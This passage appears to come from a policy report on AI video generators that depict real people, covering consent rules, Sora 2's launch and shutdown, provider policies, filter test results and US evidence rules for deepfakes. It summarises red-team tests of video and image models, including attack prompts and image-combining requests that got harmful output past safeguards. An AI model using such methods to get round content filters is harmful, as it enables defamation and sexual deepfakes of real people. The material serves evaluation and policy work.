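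These rules don't protect people who are talked about but not shown. For example, a user can enrol their own face and generate a video of themselves saying that the mayor takes bribes. The user has consented to appear, but the mayor still has a defamation claim.

### Three designs compared

A provider could skip most of these questions by choosing a single rule for all real people. It might refuse them all, allow only people who have opted in, or allow public figures until they opt out. The three designs give different answers to the same requests:

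| Request | Refuse all real people | Opt-in consent | Opt-out for public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user appears in their own birthday video | Refused | Generated | Generated, if private people can opt in |
| A comedian mocks the mayor | Refused | Refused unless the mayor agrees | Generated until the mayor objects |
| A hoaxer fakes a leak about the mayor | Refused | Refused | Generated until the mayor objects, unless another rule stops it |
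| A fan stages a concert by a dead singer | Refused | Refused unless the estate agrees | Generated until the estate objects |

Refusing every request for a video of a real person turns away even people who want to appear in their own videos. It also depends on recognising faces, so the problem of identification remains.

Requiring opt-in consent suits videos of private people and performers, and advertisements. It works poorly for political video because it lets a mayor veto satire, a power no American court would grant.

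An opt-out rule works badly in both of the mayor's cases, even though it looks like a compromise. The hoax can circulate before the mayor has heard of the generator, and the mayor can then opt out and stop the comedian as well. People would also have to monitor every new generator. An opt-out makes more sense as an extra right for someone whom users are harassing, as long as it does not cover recognisable satire.

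The six questions combine opt-in for private people with content rules for public figures. This combination takes more work than any of the three designs, and more of the decisions will be open to dispute.

### Sora 2 from launch to shutdown

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with an app that showed generated videos in a social feed. Under its written rule, real people had to opt in to appear in videos. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company blocked text prompts for public figures and any video of a real person who had not enrolled through a feature called "cameo". At launch it also restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people and accepted no video uploads. Michigan Public (2025) reported that users enrolled by filming themselves from several angles and recording themselves speaking.

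The actor Bryan Cranston had not enrolled, but users were able to generate his face and voice during the invitation-only launch. He took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. On 20 October, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), in which OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations". According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards, and Cranston thanked the company for doing so.

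Sora users also made fake footage of dead people, including Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. One video showed Martin Luther King Jr. wrestling with Malcolm X. King's daughter Bernice complained, and in mid-October OpenAI paused all depictions of King. According to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*, the company recognised "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but said public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Representatives of other historical figures could now ask OpenAI to block depictions of those figures too.

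OpenAI already had a rule that covered Cranston's case, but its filters failed to enforce it, so better filters were enough to fix the problem. In King's case, the filters worked as designed and the dispute was over the rule itself. The company ended up requiring living people to opt in and allowing depictions of dead people unless someone opts out on their behalf.

*Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami's law review, objects that this makes estates search the internet for misuse instead of preventing it. The criticism is fair for clips that exploit a dead performer's act, but weaker for depictions of history. If families controlled every depiction, a film-maker would need permission from King's heirs to show him in a re-enacted march, even with a clear label. A better rule would require the estate's consent for advertisements and imitation performances, and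 judge other depictions of dead people by the questions about plausibility and framing. That rule would have allowed some of the videos that upset King's daughter, such as one of King wrestling Malcolm X, which is tasteless but which few viewers would mistake for a real event.

Some public figures welcomed the app, including the boxer and influencer Jake Paul, who enrolled and let the public make videos of him. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the campaign group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, arguing that the company had rushed it out to beat competitors. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures only after an outcry from estates and the actors' union.

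By March 2026, OpenAI had renamed cameos "characters" and begun accepting photographs of other people. It published those rules on 23 March. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was shutting Sora down. OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the end date for outside developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios pointed to Sora's heavy use of computing power, so the closure is poor evidence that opt-in consent fails commercially or legally.

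Sora may return in another form. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) relays an October report by The Information that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a new company, which would turn it into a tool for professional film-makers. The founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The terms were not settled, and it was unclear whether the new company would receive the model's weights. Film-makers using such a tool could get consent through performers' contracts, where the main risk is an overly broad assignment of rights rather than a forged selfie.

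### Written policies at Google, xAI and Alibaba

Google's general policy on generative AI (December 2024) bans impersonating anyone, living or dead, in order to deceive, unless the user discloses the impersonation. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses. Its video products add narrower limits, such as requiring people to record their own avatars. Deception is the right test for the mayor's case, but the product limits are easier to enforce because the provider rarely sees the caption that would reveal the deception.

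The acceptable use policy that xAI published in January 2025 is shorter. It bans pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and violations of their privacy or publicity rights. It did not prevent the wave of sexualised images on X a year later, for which Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 images an hour. The policy was ambiguous about these images, since a person can argue that a bikini is not pornography. xAI's later ban on edits that put real people in revealing clothing is specific enough for a filter to apply.

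Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, releases versions of its Wan video model with open weights. Kamachee and colleagues found that the licence did not mention intimate images made without consent, and that the technical report had one sentence about filtering sexual material out of the training data. Alibaba did not answer their questions. The researchers read only English documents, so the company may have published more in Chinese. Tencent's licence for its HunyuanVideo model bans intimate images made without consent in a single bullet point.

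China's own rules are stricter than either licence. Since January 2023, services that edit faces or voices have had to prompt users to notify the person being edited and get their separate consent. But someone who downloads the model and runs it outside China won't see that prompt.

Companies revise these documents often, so rule-writers should read the latest version before borrowing from one.

### How well refusals work

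NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Sora 2 soon after its launch. It took 20 false claims that had circulated between 24 September and 10 October 2025 and asked the app for a video of each. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report in *OpenAI’s Sora* that the app produced realistic videos for 16 of them (80%). Five of the claims had originated with Russian disinformation operations. According to The Decoder, Sora made 11 of the videos at the first attempt, and many were news reports with invented presenters.

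Twenty claims are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and NewsGuard did not test whether Sora would also refuse legitimate requests. Still, the result shows a gap in rules about real people. An invented newsreader has no likeness right, so a false report that depicts no real person can pass every consent check. A provider that wants to stop such videos needs a separate rule on fake news broadcasts.

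OpenAI's own figures look much better. It ran thousands of prompts designed to get past its safeguards through a version of the model trained to comply, and then checked how its filters handled the resulting videos:

| Content | Unsafe videos blocked | Acceptable videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, using a person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Sexual, without a likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
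| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks OpenAI's rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |

The two sets of results are compatible, because OpenAI measured how well its filters enforced its own rules, while NewsGuard tested whether Sora would illustrate false claims. OpenAI published no figure for false accusations against real people, the category that matters most to the mayor. It acknowledged that classifiers cannot easily detect some deceptive content, because detection depends heavily on context.

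No comparable independent test covers the current video generators, but work on images suggests where filters are weakest. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that handle both text and pictures, using 6,802 cases. The researchers wrote descriptions of harmful results and turned each one into several kinds of request, such as generating a picture from text, editing a picture or combining two pictures. This let them compare the kinds of request while keeping the intended harm the same. Three AI models judged the outputs, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample.

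| Model | Harmful output when asked for pictures | Harmful output when asked for text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% to 34.8% | 5.5% to 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.5% to 53.9% | 26.5% to 36.4% |

Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates are out of date. The gap between pictures and text is more likely to persist. GPT-5's worst results came from combining pictures, each of which can be harmless on its own. For example, a photograph of the mayor and a photograph of an envelope are both innocent, but the finished scene can show the mayor taking a bribe. Filters therefore have to examine the output. Lee and colleagues also found the models fairly robust against sexual content but weaker on violence and on illegal or dangerous acts, so a provider should not assume that a filter that blocks nudity will also block scenes of bribery.

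Complicated rules also cause errors. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models written safety policies and 1,000 conversations, and asked which rules each conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent of one another. That fell to 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others, and to 12.9% when the policies used unfamiliar invented concepts. This scoring is stricter than a video provider needs, because one missed rule makes the whole answer wrong, while the provider mainly needs the right final decision. But the decline suggests avoiding long policies full of cross-references. Software should put the six questions to the model one at a time, with any exception stated beside the rule it modifies.

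### The price of a mistaken refusal

In an invented example, a generator receives 1,000,000 requests. Of these, 20,000 ask for video of a real person, and 1,000 of those break the rules. A filter that catches 95% of the violations stops 950 and misses 50. If it also wrongly refuses 10% of the other 19,000, or 1,900 requests, two-thirds of its refusals are mistaken.

Making the filter stricter has a price, as does making it cruder. The table compares that filter with a stricter version, and with one that matches the rates OpenAI reported for sexual content using a likeness:

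| Filter | Violations stopped | Violations missed | Lawful requests blocked | Refusals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly refuses 10% | 950 | 50 | 1,900 | 67% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly refuses 30% | 990 | 10 | 5,700 | 85% |
| Catches 98.4%, wrongly refuses 2.4% | 984 | 16 | 456 | 32% |

The second filter stops 40 more violations than the first but also blocks 3,800 more lawful requests, or 95 for each extra violation stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the content. OpenAI's rates would be far better on both measures, but they come from its own test prompts and may not hold for ordinary traffic.

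These figures also assume that the provider knows which 20,000 requests show a real person. If it flags 1% of the other 980,000 by mistake, the filter receives another 9,800 requests, and the first version wrongly refuses 980 of them. Three in four refusals would then be mistakes. Improving face recognition could therefore prevent more wrongful refusals than refining the rules on satire.

For sexual content, missing a violation is clearly worse than blocking a legitimate request. Victims can't undo the exposure, and few people have a lawful need for a realistic nude of someone who hasn't agreed to it. Blocking 95 legitimate requests to stop one such video may be worthwhile, since most of those 95 users can change the clothing and try again. For sexual content involving minors, no plausible number of legitimate videos blocked would justify a looser filter.

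Mistakenly refusing a request for an advertisement mostly just delays it, because a company that really has the actor's permission can send the contract. The provider can therefore ask for proof of permission often.

For political satire, the balance instead favors a looser filter. Filters tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the errors would fall on the same comedians, and a sketch may be worthless by the time a reviewer releases it two weeks later. A stricter filter would block dozens of jokes to stop one hoax, which the politician it depicts can answer in public. In the last days before an election, the politician may not have time to answer, which is a reason to tighten the rule temporarily for realistic scenes of candidates of any party. The provider should announce the dates in advance so that nobody suspects it of reacting to a particular video.

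A provider should suspend accounts only for clear abuse, such as any attempt to sexualise a child, and should attach no further penalty to an ordinary refusal. Suppose instead that it suspends any account after three refusals, and a comedian makes 20 lawful requests about real people. If the filter has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing each one, the comedian has about a one in three chance of suspension. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm (2026) criticises this kind of punishment, drawing partly on first-hand experience of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Using a European Union database, Grimm counts more than 20 million account suspensions a month across online platforms in the second half of 2025. Most had nothing to do with video generators, but the figure shows how routine the penalty has become.

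A refusal should also state the rule behind it. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) examines 254 comments under 41 Sora videos and reports complaints that moderation was inconsistent or opaque. Many of the commenters also discouraged others from misusing real people's images. The sample is small, but it suggests that users don't object to limits as such. An explanation like "This looks like a real recording of a named person taking money" lets the comedian see what to change. A hoaxer would see it too, but adding the receipt for "one bribe" would spoil the hoax.

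### Models without a gate

Consent checks, refusals and suspensions all disappear once a user runs an open-weight model at home. Of the measures a developer can take before release, removing sexual material from the training data is the best documented. Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion models on loosely filtered internet pictures in 2022, filtered out adult content for version 2 later that year, and apparently relaxed the filter for a 2023 model called SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a site where people share modified models, for sexual images made with each generation:

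| Model | Sexual images found | Modified models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per non-sexual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The raw counts exaggerate the effect of filtering, making it look almost perfect, because people used version 2 much less for everything. The last column adjusts for this by showing the ratio of sexual to non-sexual models, which fell by more than half with version 2, then more than tripled with SDXL. Version 2 may have been unpopular partly because of the filter, since users complained that it was bad at nudity and at celebrities. A company that filters its next model could therefore lose users.

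Developers of open video models report few safeguards against sexual content. Of the ten popular models Kamachee and colleagues examined, only two had developers who said they had filtered sexual material from the training data, and none had a described safeguard added after training. Half of the licences mentioned intimate images made without consent. Filtering also doesn't guarantee that a model won't be used to make sexual videos. Wan remained disproportionately popular for this purpose even though Alibaba said it had filtered all of the model's training data. Research on image models suggests that developers can also remove a trained model's ability to generate sexual content in a way that partly resists retraining, but most current methods are fragile.

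Sites that distribute models can act where the developer did not. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned models built to reproduce real people. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face. Hugging Face already prohibited sexual content made without consent, but it left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests. Civitai's ban still made the models harder to find. A distributor can also judge a model built to imitate one actress far more easily than it can judge a general-purpose generator.

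These measures work best against sexual deepfakes, because a developer can leave nudity out of the training data and still sell a useful product. The video of the mayor's bribe shows an office, two people in suits and an envelope, and a video generator trained without such things would not be useful.

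## How courts decide whether a video is genuine

If someone makes the bribe clip with an open-weight model and later offers it as evidence in a lawsuit, the judge may be the first person who can demand to know where it came from. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers this in federal courts, and most states have a similar rule. The party offering the video is called the proponent, and the party resisting it is called the opponent.

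### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

Rule 901 requires the party offering a video to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the video is what the party claims it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could believe that claim. If so, the jury decides whether to believe it. A judge who suspects that a video is fake may therefore have to let the jury see it.

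Whether a video counts as authentic depends largely on what the party offering it claims it is. If the mayor sues the person who posted the fake leak, the mayor will offer the clip as a copy of that post. The clip is authentic for this purpose, even though it is fake, because the mayor claims only that the defendant posted it. A company that offers the same file as a recording of a bribe must present enough evidence to support a finding that a camera recorded one.

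Rule 104 divides decisions about evidence between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most questions of admissibility, such as whether an expert's method is reliable, and the party offering the evidence must show that the necessary facts are more likely true than not. Rule 104(b) sets a lower standard for evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. Under that standard, the judge checks only that a jury could reasonably find that fact. A video of a mayor taking a bribe is relevant only if it is genuine, so courts normally apply the lower standard to authenticity.

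Jesse Furman, the judge shown in a Nazi uniform in the AI video on X, chairs the federal committee that drafts evidence rules. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) proposes clarifying Rule 104(a) by adding the more-likely-than-not standard, which the rule currently omits. The new sentence would apply only where no other rule sets a different standard, so Rule 901 would keep its lower one.

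### Witnesses, recording systems and certificates

The simplest way to authenticate a video is to call someone who saw the event. The witness testifies that the footage fairly and accurately shows what happened, and doesn't need to have filmed it. For example, if a mayor really took an envelope from a builder, the builder could authenticate a recording of it in a few sentences.

When nobody saw the event, the party offering the video can rely on evidence about the recording system instead. Lawyers call this the "silent witness" route. A shop manager might explain where the camera was, how it stored footage and who exported the file. Courts differ over how much explanation they need. In *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, a trial court admitted footage that a home security camera had recorded automatically, although nobody had testified about the type of camera, the software used to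 download the file or how either worked. The appeals court declined to rehear the case.

Iowa's courts disagreed over the use of a video of another video as evidence. A convenience store had supplied the wrong time stamp for its footage of a fight, so prosecutors used a police officer's body-camera recording of the store's video. The state's Court of Appeals overturned the conviction in an opinion by Tabor (2025). The Iowa Supreme Court vacated that decision and held that a video of a video is admissible with a proper foundation, according to Laird's *A video of a video could be used as evidence* (2025). The ruling is practical, but a recording of a screen lacks the original file's metadata, which an expert would want to examine if anyone alleged a deepfake.

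Since 2017, the rules have allowed a written certificate to replace a live witness for some electronic evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The certifier usually compares hash values, which are short strings calculated from a file's contents. If the copy and the original have the same hash, they are for practical purposes identical. The party offering the evidence must give the other side advance notice so that it can challenge the certificate.

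A matching hash doesn't show that the original was genuine. If a forger saved an AI-generated video of a bribe on a phone and had a technician copy the phone, the hashes of the original and the copy would still match.

### When the room looks right

The party offering a video as evidence can also point to details in the footage. In *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothes and body, and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video. The defendant argued that AI could have made it, but his lawyer offered only well-known examples of deepfakes and no evidence that anyone had manipulated this recording. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his conviction, as Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*.

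New York's highest court was more suspicious in *Matter of M.S.*, decided 4–3 in February 2026. The case concerned videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) quote the majority's view that matching details in a video to a real room had become "a more suspect form of authentication", because forgers often start from genuine pictures. The majority also noted that someone who had held the videos was technically skilled. Judge Madeline Singas objected in dissent that any litigant could now say "deepfake" and force the other side to find an expert.

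The majority was right about rooms, but it gave too little weight to how hard some details are to learn. A forger can easily reproduce the mayor's desk and curtains from press photographs, but few people could have known what the woman in Iowa was wearing in bed. Matching details are good evidence when they narrow the list of people who could have made a fake. The judge can then ask whether anyone on that list had a reason to make one.

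Recognising a voice raises the same difficulty. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), the defendant claimed that a recorded telephone call was a deepfake, but a federal court in Virginia accepted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, points out in its papers that voice clones can fool people who know the speaker.

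### Two frauds

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California housing case, the plaintiffs submitted two videos of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with another exhibit that showed the real person. The figures in the two videos spoke in a monotone, their mouths did not match their words, and their accent and gestures were wrong. One file's metadata listed an iPhone 6, although the plaintiffs' account required features that only an iPhone 15 or later had. Kolakowski concluded that generative AI had made both videos and dismissed the whole case as a sanction.

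The judge remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to analyse them. The fakes she caught were crude, and Capra called the case "one of the worst deepfakes ever", so her success is little evidence of how a judge would handle a good one.

*United States v. Hernandez* involved an informant in Texas who gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later had the case against that person dismissed without explaining why on the court record. The truth came out in open court in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that AI made the recordings.

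A stricter Rule 901 would not have prevented the indictment, because most of the evidence rules don't apply before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring federal charges. Fake recordings can also be a risk in emergency hearings. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice to fake a threat and that a judge would sign a restraining order against him "every single time".

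### The working draft of Rule 901(c)

Furman's committee has prepared a rule for disputed AI evidence without proposing to adopt it. The May 2026 draft works in two steps:

1. The opponent must present evidence sufficient to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the exhibit, in whole or in part.
2. If the opponent does so, the proponent must persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely authentic than not.

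| What the opponent offers | Under Rule 901 today | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that the video could be a deepfake | The proponent needs only to meet the usual low threshold | No change |
| Evidence that would let a reasonable jury find fabrication | The low threshold still applies, and the jury normally weighs both sides | The judge admits the video only if it is more likely genuine than not |

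The draft would also cover exhibits authenticated by certificate under Rule 902. Unless the judge allowed otherwise, the opponent would have to give reasonable notice before trial, so that neither side would surprise the other with competing experts in front of the jury.

According to a draft committee note, testimony from someone "with knowledge" will not ordinarily satisfy the higher standard, because a deepfake may have fooled the witness. That reasoning fits a friend who recognises the mayor's face, but it is less convincing for the builder, who knows whether the payment happened. The builder's testimony that the video is genuine would be false only if the builder lied or missed a small alteration in the footage.

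The draft leaves it unclear whether a sworn denial is enough for the first step. If the mayor testifies, "I was never in that room," a reasonable jury might believe it and infer that the video is fake. Accepting a denial alone would let anyone willing to lie under oath trigger an inquiry. Requiring an expert would shut out honest people who can't afford one, especially in criminal cases. A sensible compromise is to accept a denial that includes facts the other side can check, such as where the mayor was that afternoon.

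Another difficulty is that the draft covers only generative AI. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, persuaded the committee that a rule on all AI would also cover harmless tools such as sharpening filters. But a party who challenges a video over a suspicious cut may not know whether the forger used a video generator or ordinary editing software. The committee has asked for advice on whether to broaden the rule.

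### Rival proposals

Retired federal judge Paul Grimm and the professor Maura Grossman proposed their own Rule 901(c), which the committee considered in November 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025). The revised version would require the party challenging the evidence to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated it. The party offering the evidence would then have to show that its value as proof outweighed its potential to prejudice the challenging party.

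That test lets a judge consider the harm a convincing fake could do. But the judge must weigh the video's value as evidence before deciding whether it is genuine, and a fake video of a bribe has no value as proof that the bribe happened. A video might also be admitted because it would prove so much if it were real. The committee's draft avoids this problem by focusing on whether the video is authentic.

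Under Delfino's original proposal, the judge would decide whether a recording was authentic, and the jurors would have to accept that decision. This would stop lawyers from inviting jurors to distrust a recording that a judge had already examined. It would also make a judge's mistake harder to correct, because a defendant could no longer ask the jury to reject a fake that the judge had accepted.

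Edward Cheng, another law professor, thinks courts need no new rule. He argues that jurors have trusted recordings because good forgeries were rare, and that they will trust recordings less as forgeries become common. A video will then be only as credible as the person who presents it. Capra replied that this adjustment could take years, during which deepfakes would fool jurors. He added that a general loss of trust would make jurors doubt genuine videos as well as fake ones. Jurors might become more cautious on average, as Cheng expects, but the innocent person in the Texas case needed someone to test one particular recording.

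### Whether judges can spot fakes better than jurors

The committee's draft gives judges more power, and Capra argued that they would be better than jurors at identifying deepfakes, partly because they would see more of them. A 2026 study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier offers little support for relying on judges to spot fakes by looking. The researchers tested 1,783 adults on 28 items. Participants' accuracy on video was below chance, and those with legal training had no advantage.

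A score below chance means people would have done better by tossing a coin. The large number of participants makes the average for these 28 items precise, but it doesn't make the items representative of all the recordings that might reach a court. Suppose ten of the items were videos, and people judged nine of them correctly 52% of the time but the tenth, an excellent fake, only 10% of the time. Their average would be just under 48%, so a single clip would have moved the result from slightly above chance to slightly below it.

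Results from other clips differ. Volunteers tested by Shykula and colleagues were right about 64% of the time, averaged across real and generated clips. The study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier is therefore good evidence that some fakes mislead most people, but weaker evidence of how often jurors would be wrong. If people with and without legal training judge the same items, an unusual clip is less likely to distort the comparison between them.

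Judges have an advantage that the study did not test. They can order a party to hand over a phone, hear experts without the jury present, and ask who has had the file. A guide from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute suggests questions of this kind. Kolakowski had metadata and a genuine video of the witness for comparison. Jurors would have had these only if a party had put them in evidence.

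### Why the committee waited

Rule-making is slow. Capra calculated that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028, even if the committee published it for comment in spring 2026. He suggested publishing it that spring and withdrawing it if few deepfakes appeared. The committee chose instead to keep a draft ready, because it had found few examples of courts dealing with deepfakes.

It also relied on a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. In January 2026 the centre asked federal trial-level judges whether any litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. It received 931 responses, a 45% response rate. Fifteen judges had seen such a challenge, and ten of those had seen only one.

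| | Judges who had met a challenge | Judges who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 15 | 914 |
| Would require an initial showing from the challenger | Not asked in this form | 745 of 905 who answered (82%) |
| Favoured amending the rules | 5 of 15 (33%) | 487 of 889 who answered (55%) |

The judges with experience were less keen on an amendment, which suggests that they found the existing rules adequate, but there were only 15 of them, so the true share in favour among all such judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The centre also asked 17 judges, these 15 and two who had not answered the opening question, whether they had actually required an initial showing. Eight had and nine had not. This split is a better argument for a written rule than the headline figures, because it means the same bare accusation can trigger an inquiry in one courtroom and not in another.

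The survey counted challenges, so it could not measure fakes that nobody noticed. It also could not show whether judges had heard many false claims of fakery, because it did not cover how the challenges ended.

The committee planned to consult technologists and lawyers in October 2026 at what LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes as a symposium on whether the AI drafts were necessary and how to make them workable. OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to tell whether recordings are genuine, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define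 AI. No formal decision to adopt or abandon Rule 901(c) has been widely reported, so Rule 901's ordinary threshold still applies.

### AI evidence that nobody disguises

Draft Rule 707 covers output that the proponent openly attributes to AI, such as a program's conclusion that two faces match. Courts applying it would ask whether the output is reliable, since nobody disputes where it came from.

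An expert who relies on a program to judge whether a video is genuine already has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid that scrutiny by having an office assistant run the program and print the result. The revised draft of Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the printout and would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate.

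Both draft rules could apply in a dispute over the mayor clip. Suppose the mayor's lawyer runs a deepfake detector and offers its printed score, "86% likely fake", to the jury. Rule 901(c) would apply to the clip, and Rule 707 would apply to the score because the lawyer is using AI output as expert opinion. The judge could still consider the score when deciding whether to admit the clip, because the evidence rules mostly don't bind judges on preliminary questions.

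Courts should be careful with software that detects fake video. If ten of 1,000 video exhibits were fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings would flag nine fakes and 99 genuine videos, so only about one in twelve flagged videos would be fake. General chatbots are no substitute for a detector, since three leading ones failed to identify between 78% and 95% of Sora videos as AI-generated once the watermarks had been removed, according to a NewsGuard test included in the committee's papers.

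The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, then revised it in May 2026 and declined to advance it. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

### The liar's dividend

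Convincing fakes also help people who want to disown genuine recordings. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Law360's *The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is a Deepfake. Now What?* gives the example of Joshua Doolin, a defendant in a case about the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, who refused to agree that publicly available videos of the riot were authentic.

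When a public figure claims that a genuine recording is fake, the claim can sound plausible. In 2023, during a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recordings of Elon Musk discussing its driver-assistance system were genuine, noting that he was often the subject of deepfakes. The California judge found the argument deeply troubling because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they said on camera.

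Even a weak accusation that a video was altered costs the other side money. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man sued after a confrontation with casino security. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the footage and alleged that someone had inserted words he never said. The police supplied a declaration from a systems administrator, the casino's side supplied a forensic report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the allegation.

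Draft Rule 901(c) would stop an unsupported accusation from triggering that kind of inquiry, but it would not directly stop lawyers from repeating the accusation to a jury. Judges can already stop them under other powers. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily someone could fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York set aside a judgment after defence counsel told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

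Some judges don't use these powers. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a California court refused a defendant access to the government's wiretap equipment but left him free to argue to the jury that the recordings were fabricated. The defendant in *Amyda* made the same argument at trial without evidence but was convicted. That is somewhat reassuring, but we can't tell from one verdict how often the argument works.

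### Duties on lawyers and guidance for judges

A Louisiana law that took effect in August 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. Lawyers can face contempt proceedings and professional discipline if they knew or should have known that an exhibit was false or artificially manipulated and did not disclose this.

A duty of this kind applies earlier than Rule 901(c) and can keep a fake out of court before the opponent has spent anything. It would have required a lawyer with the bribe clip to ask the client where it came from and whether the original device still existed. But it does not change the standard for admitting a video, and a lawyer who makes careful enquiries can still be fooled. It also gives little protection against fakes submitted by people who represent themselves.

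Canada's federal evidence statute, much like Rule 901, requires a person offering an electronic document to have evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what they claim. For video, Canada's Supreme Court wrote in *R. v. Nikolovski* (1996) that a tape is admissible once someone establishes that it is unaltered and shows the scene of the crime. Alberta's Court of Appeal was more flexible in *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), holding that the prosecution need not rule out every alteration if the recording is substantially accurate and fair. The distinction between alteration and inaccuracy is useful for AI because phones routinely sharpen and brighten what they record.

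In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidelines to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Guidance can be updated much faster than a rule of evidence and can prompt a judge to ask for the original file, but it does not change what a party must prove. Ontario's draft rules would create formal requirements for civil cases. Like the American drafts, they distinguish evidence that a party admits making with AI from evidence that an opponent says is fabricated. This distinction is worth keeping because a disclosed reconstruction of an accident needs different checks from a forged recording of it.

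### The fake bribe offered as real

Suppose a company loses a road contract, sues the town and offers the generated clip as proof that the mayor took a bribe. An employee testifies that the file arrived anonymously and that the room looks like the mayor's office. The company has no eyewitness, camera or original device. A judge following the New York majority would probably exclude the clip. A more permissive judge might find the employee's testimony just sufficient and let the jury decide whether the clip is genuine.

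The mayor's lawyer then produces an airline record placing the mayor in another city at the time shown on the clip. A video provider also finds a log of a prompt for the same scene, submitted two days before the file arrived. Under the draft rule, this evidence would easily be enough to make the company prove that the clip was more likely genuine than not, which the company could not do. Under Rule 901 today, the judge could exclude the clip only if no reasonable jury could still find it genuine. The log might justify that conclusion, but the airline record alone might not, since the camera's clock could have been set wrong.

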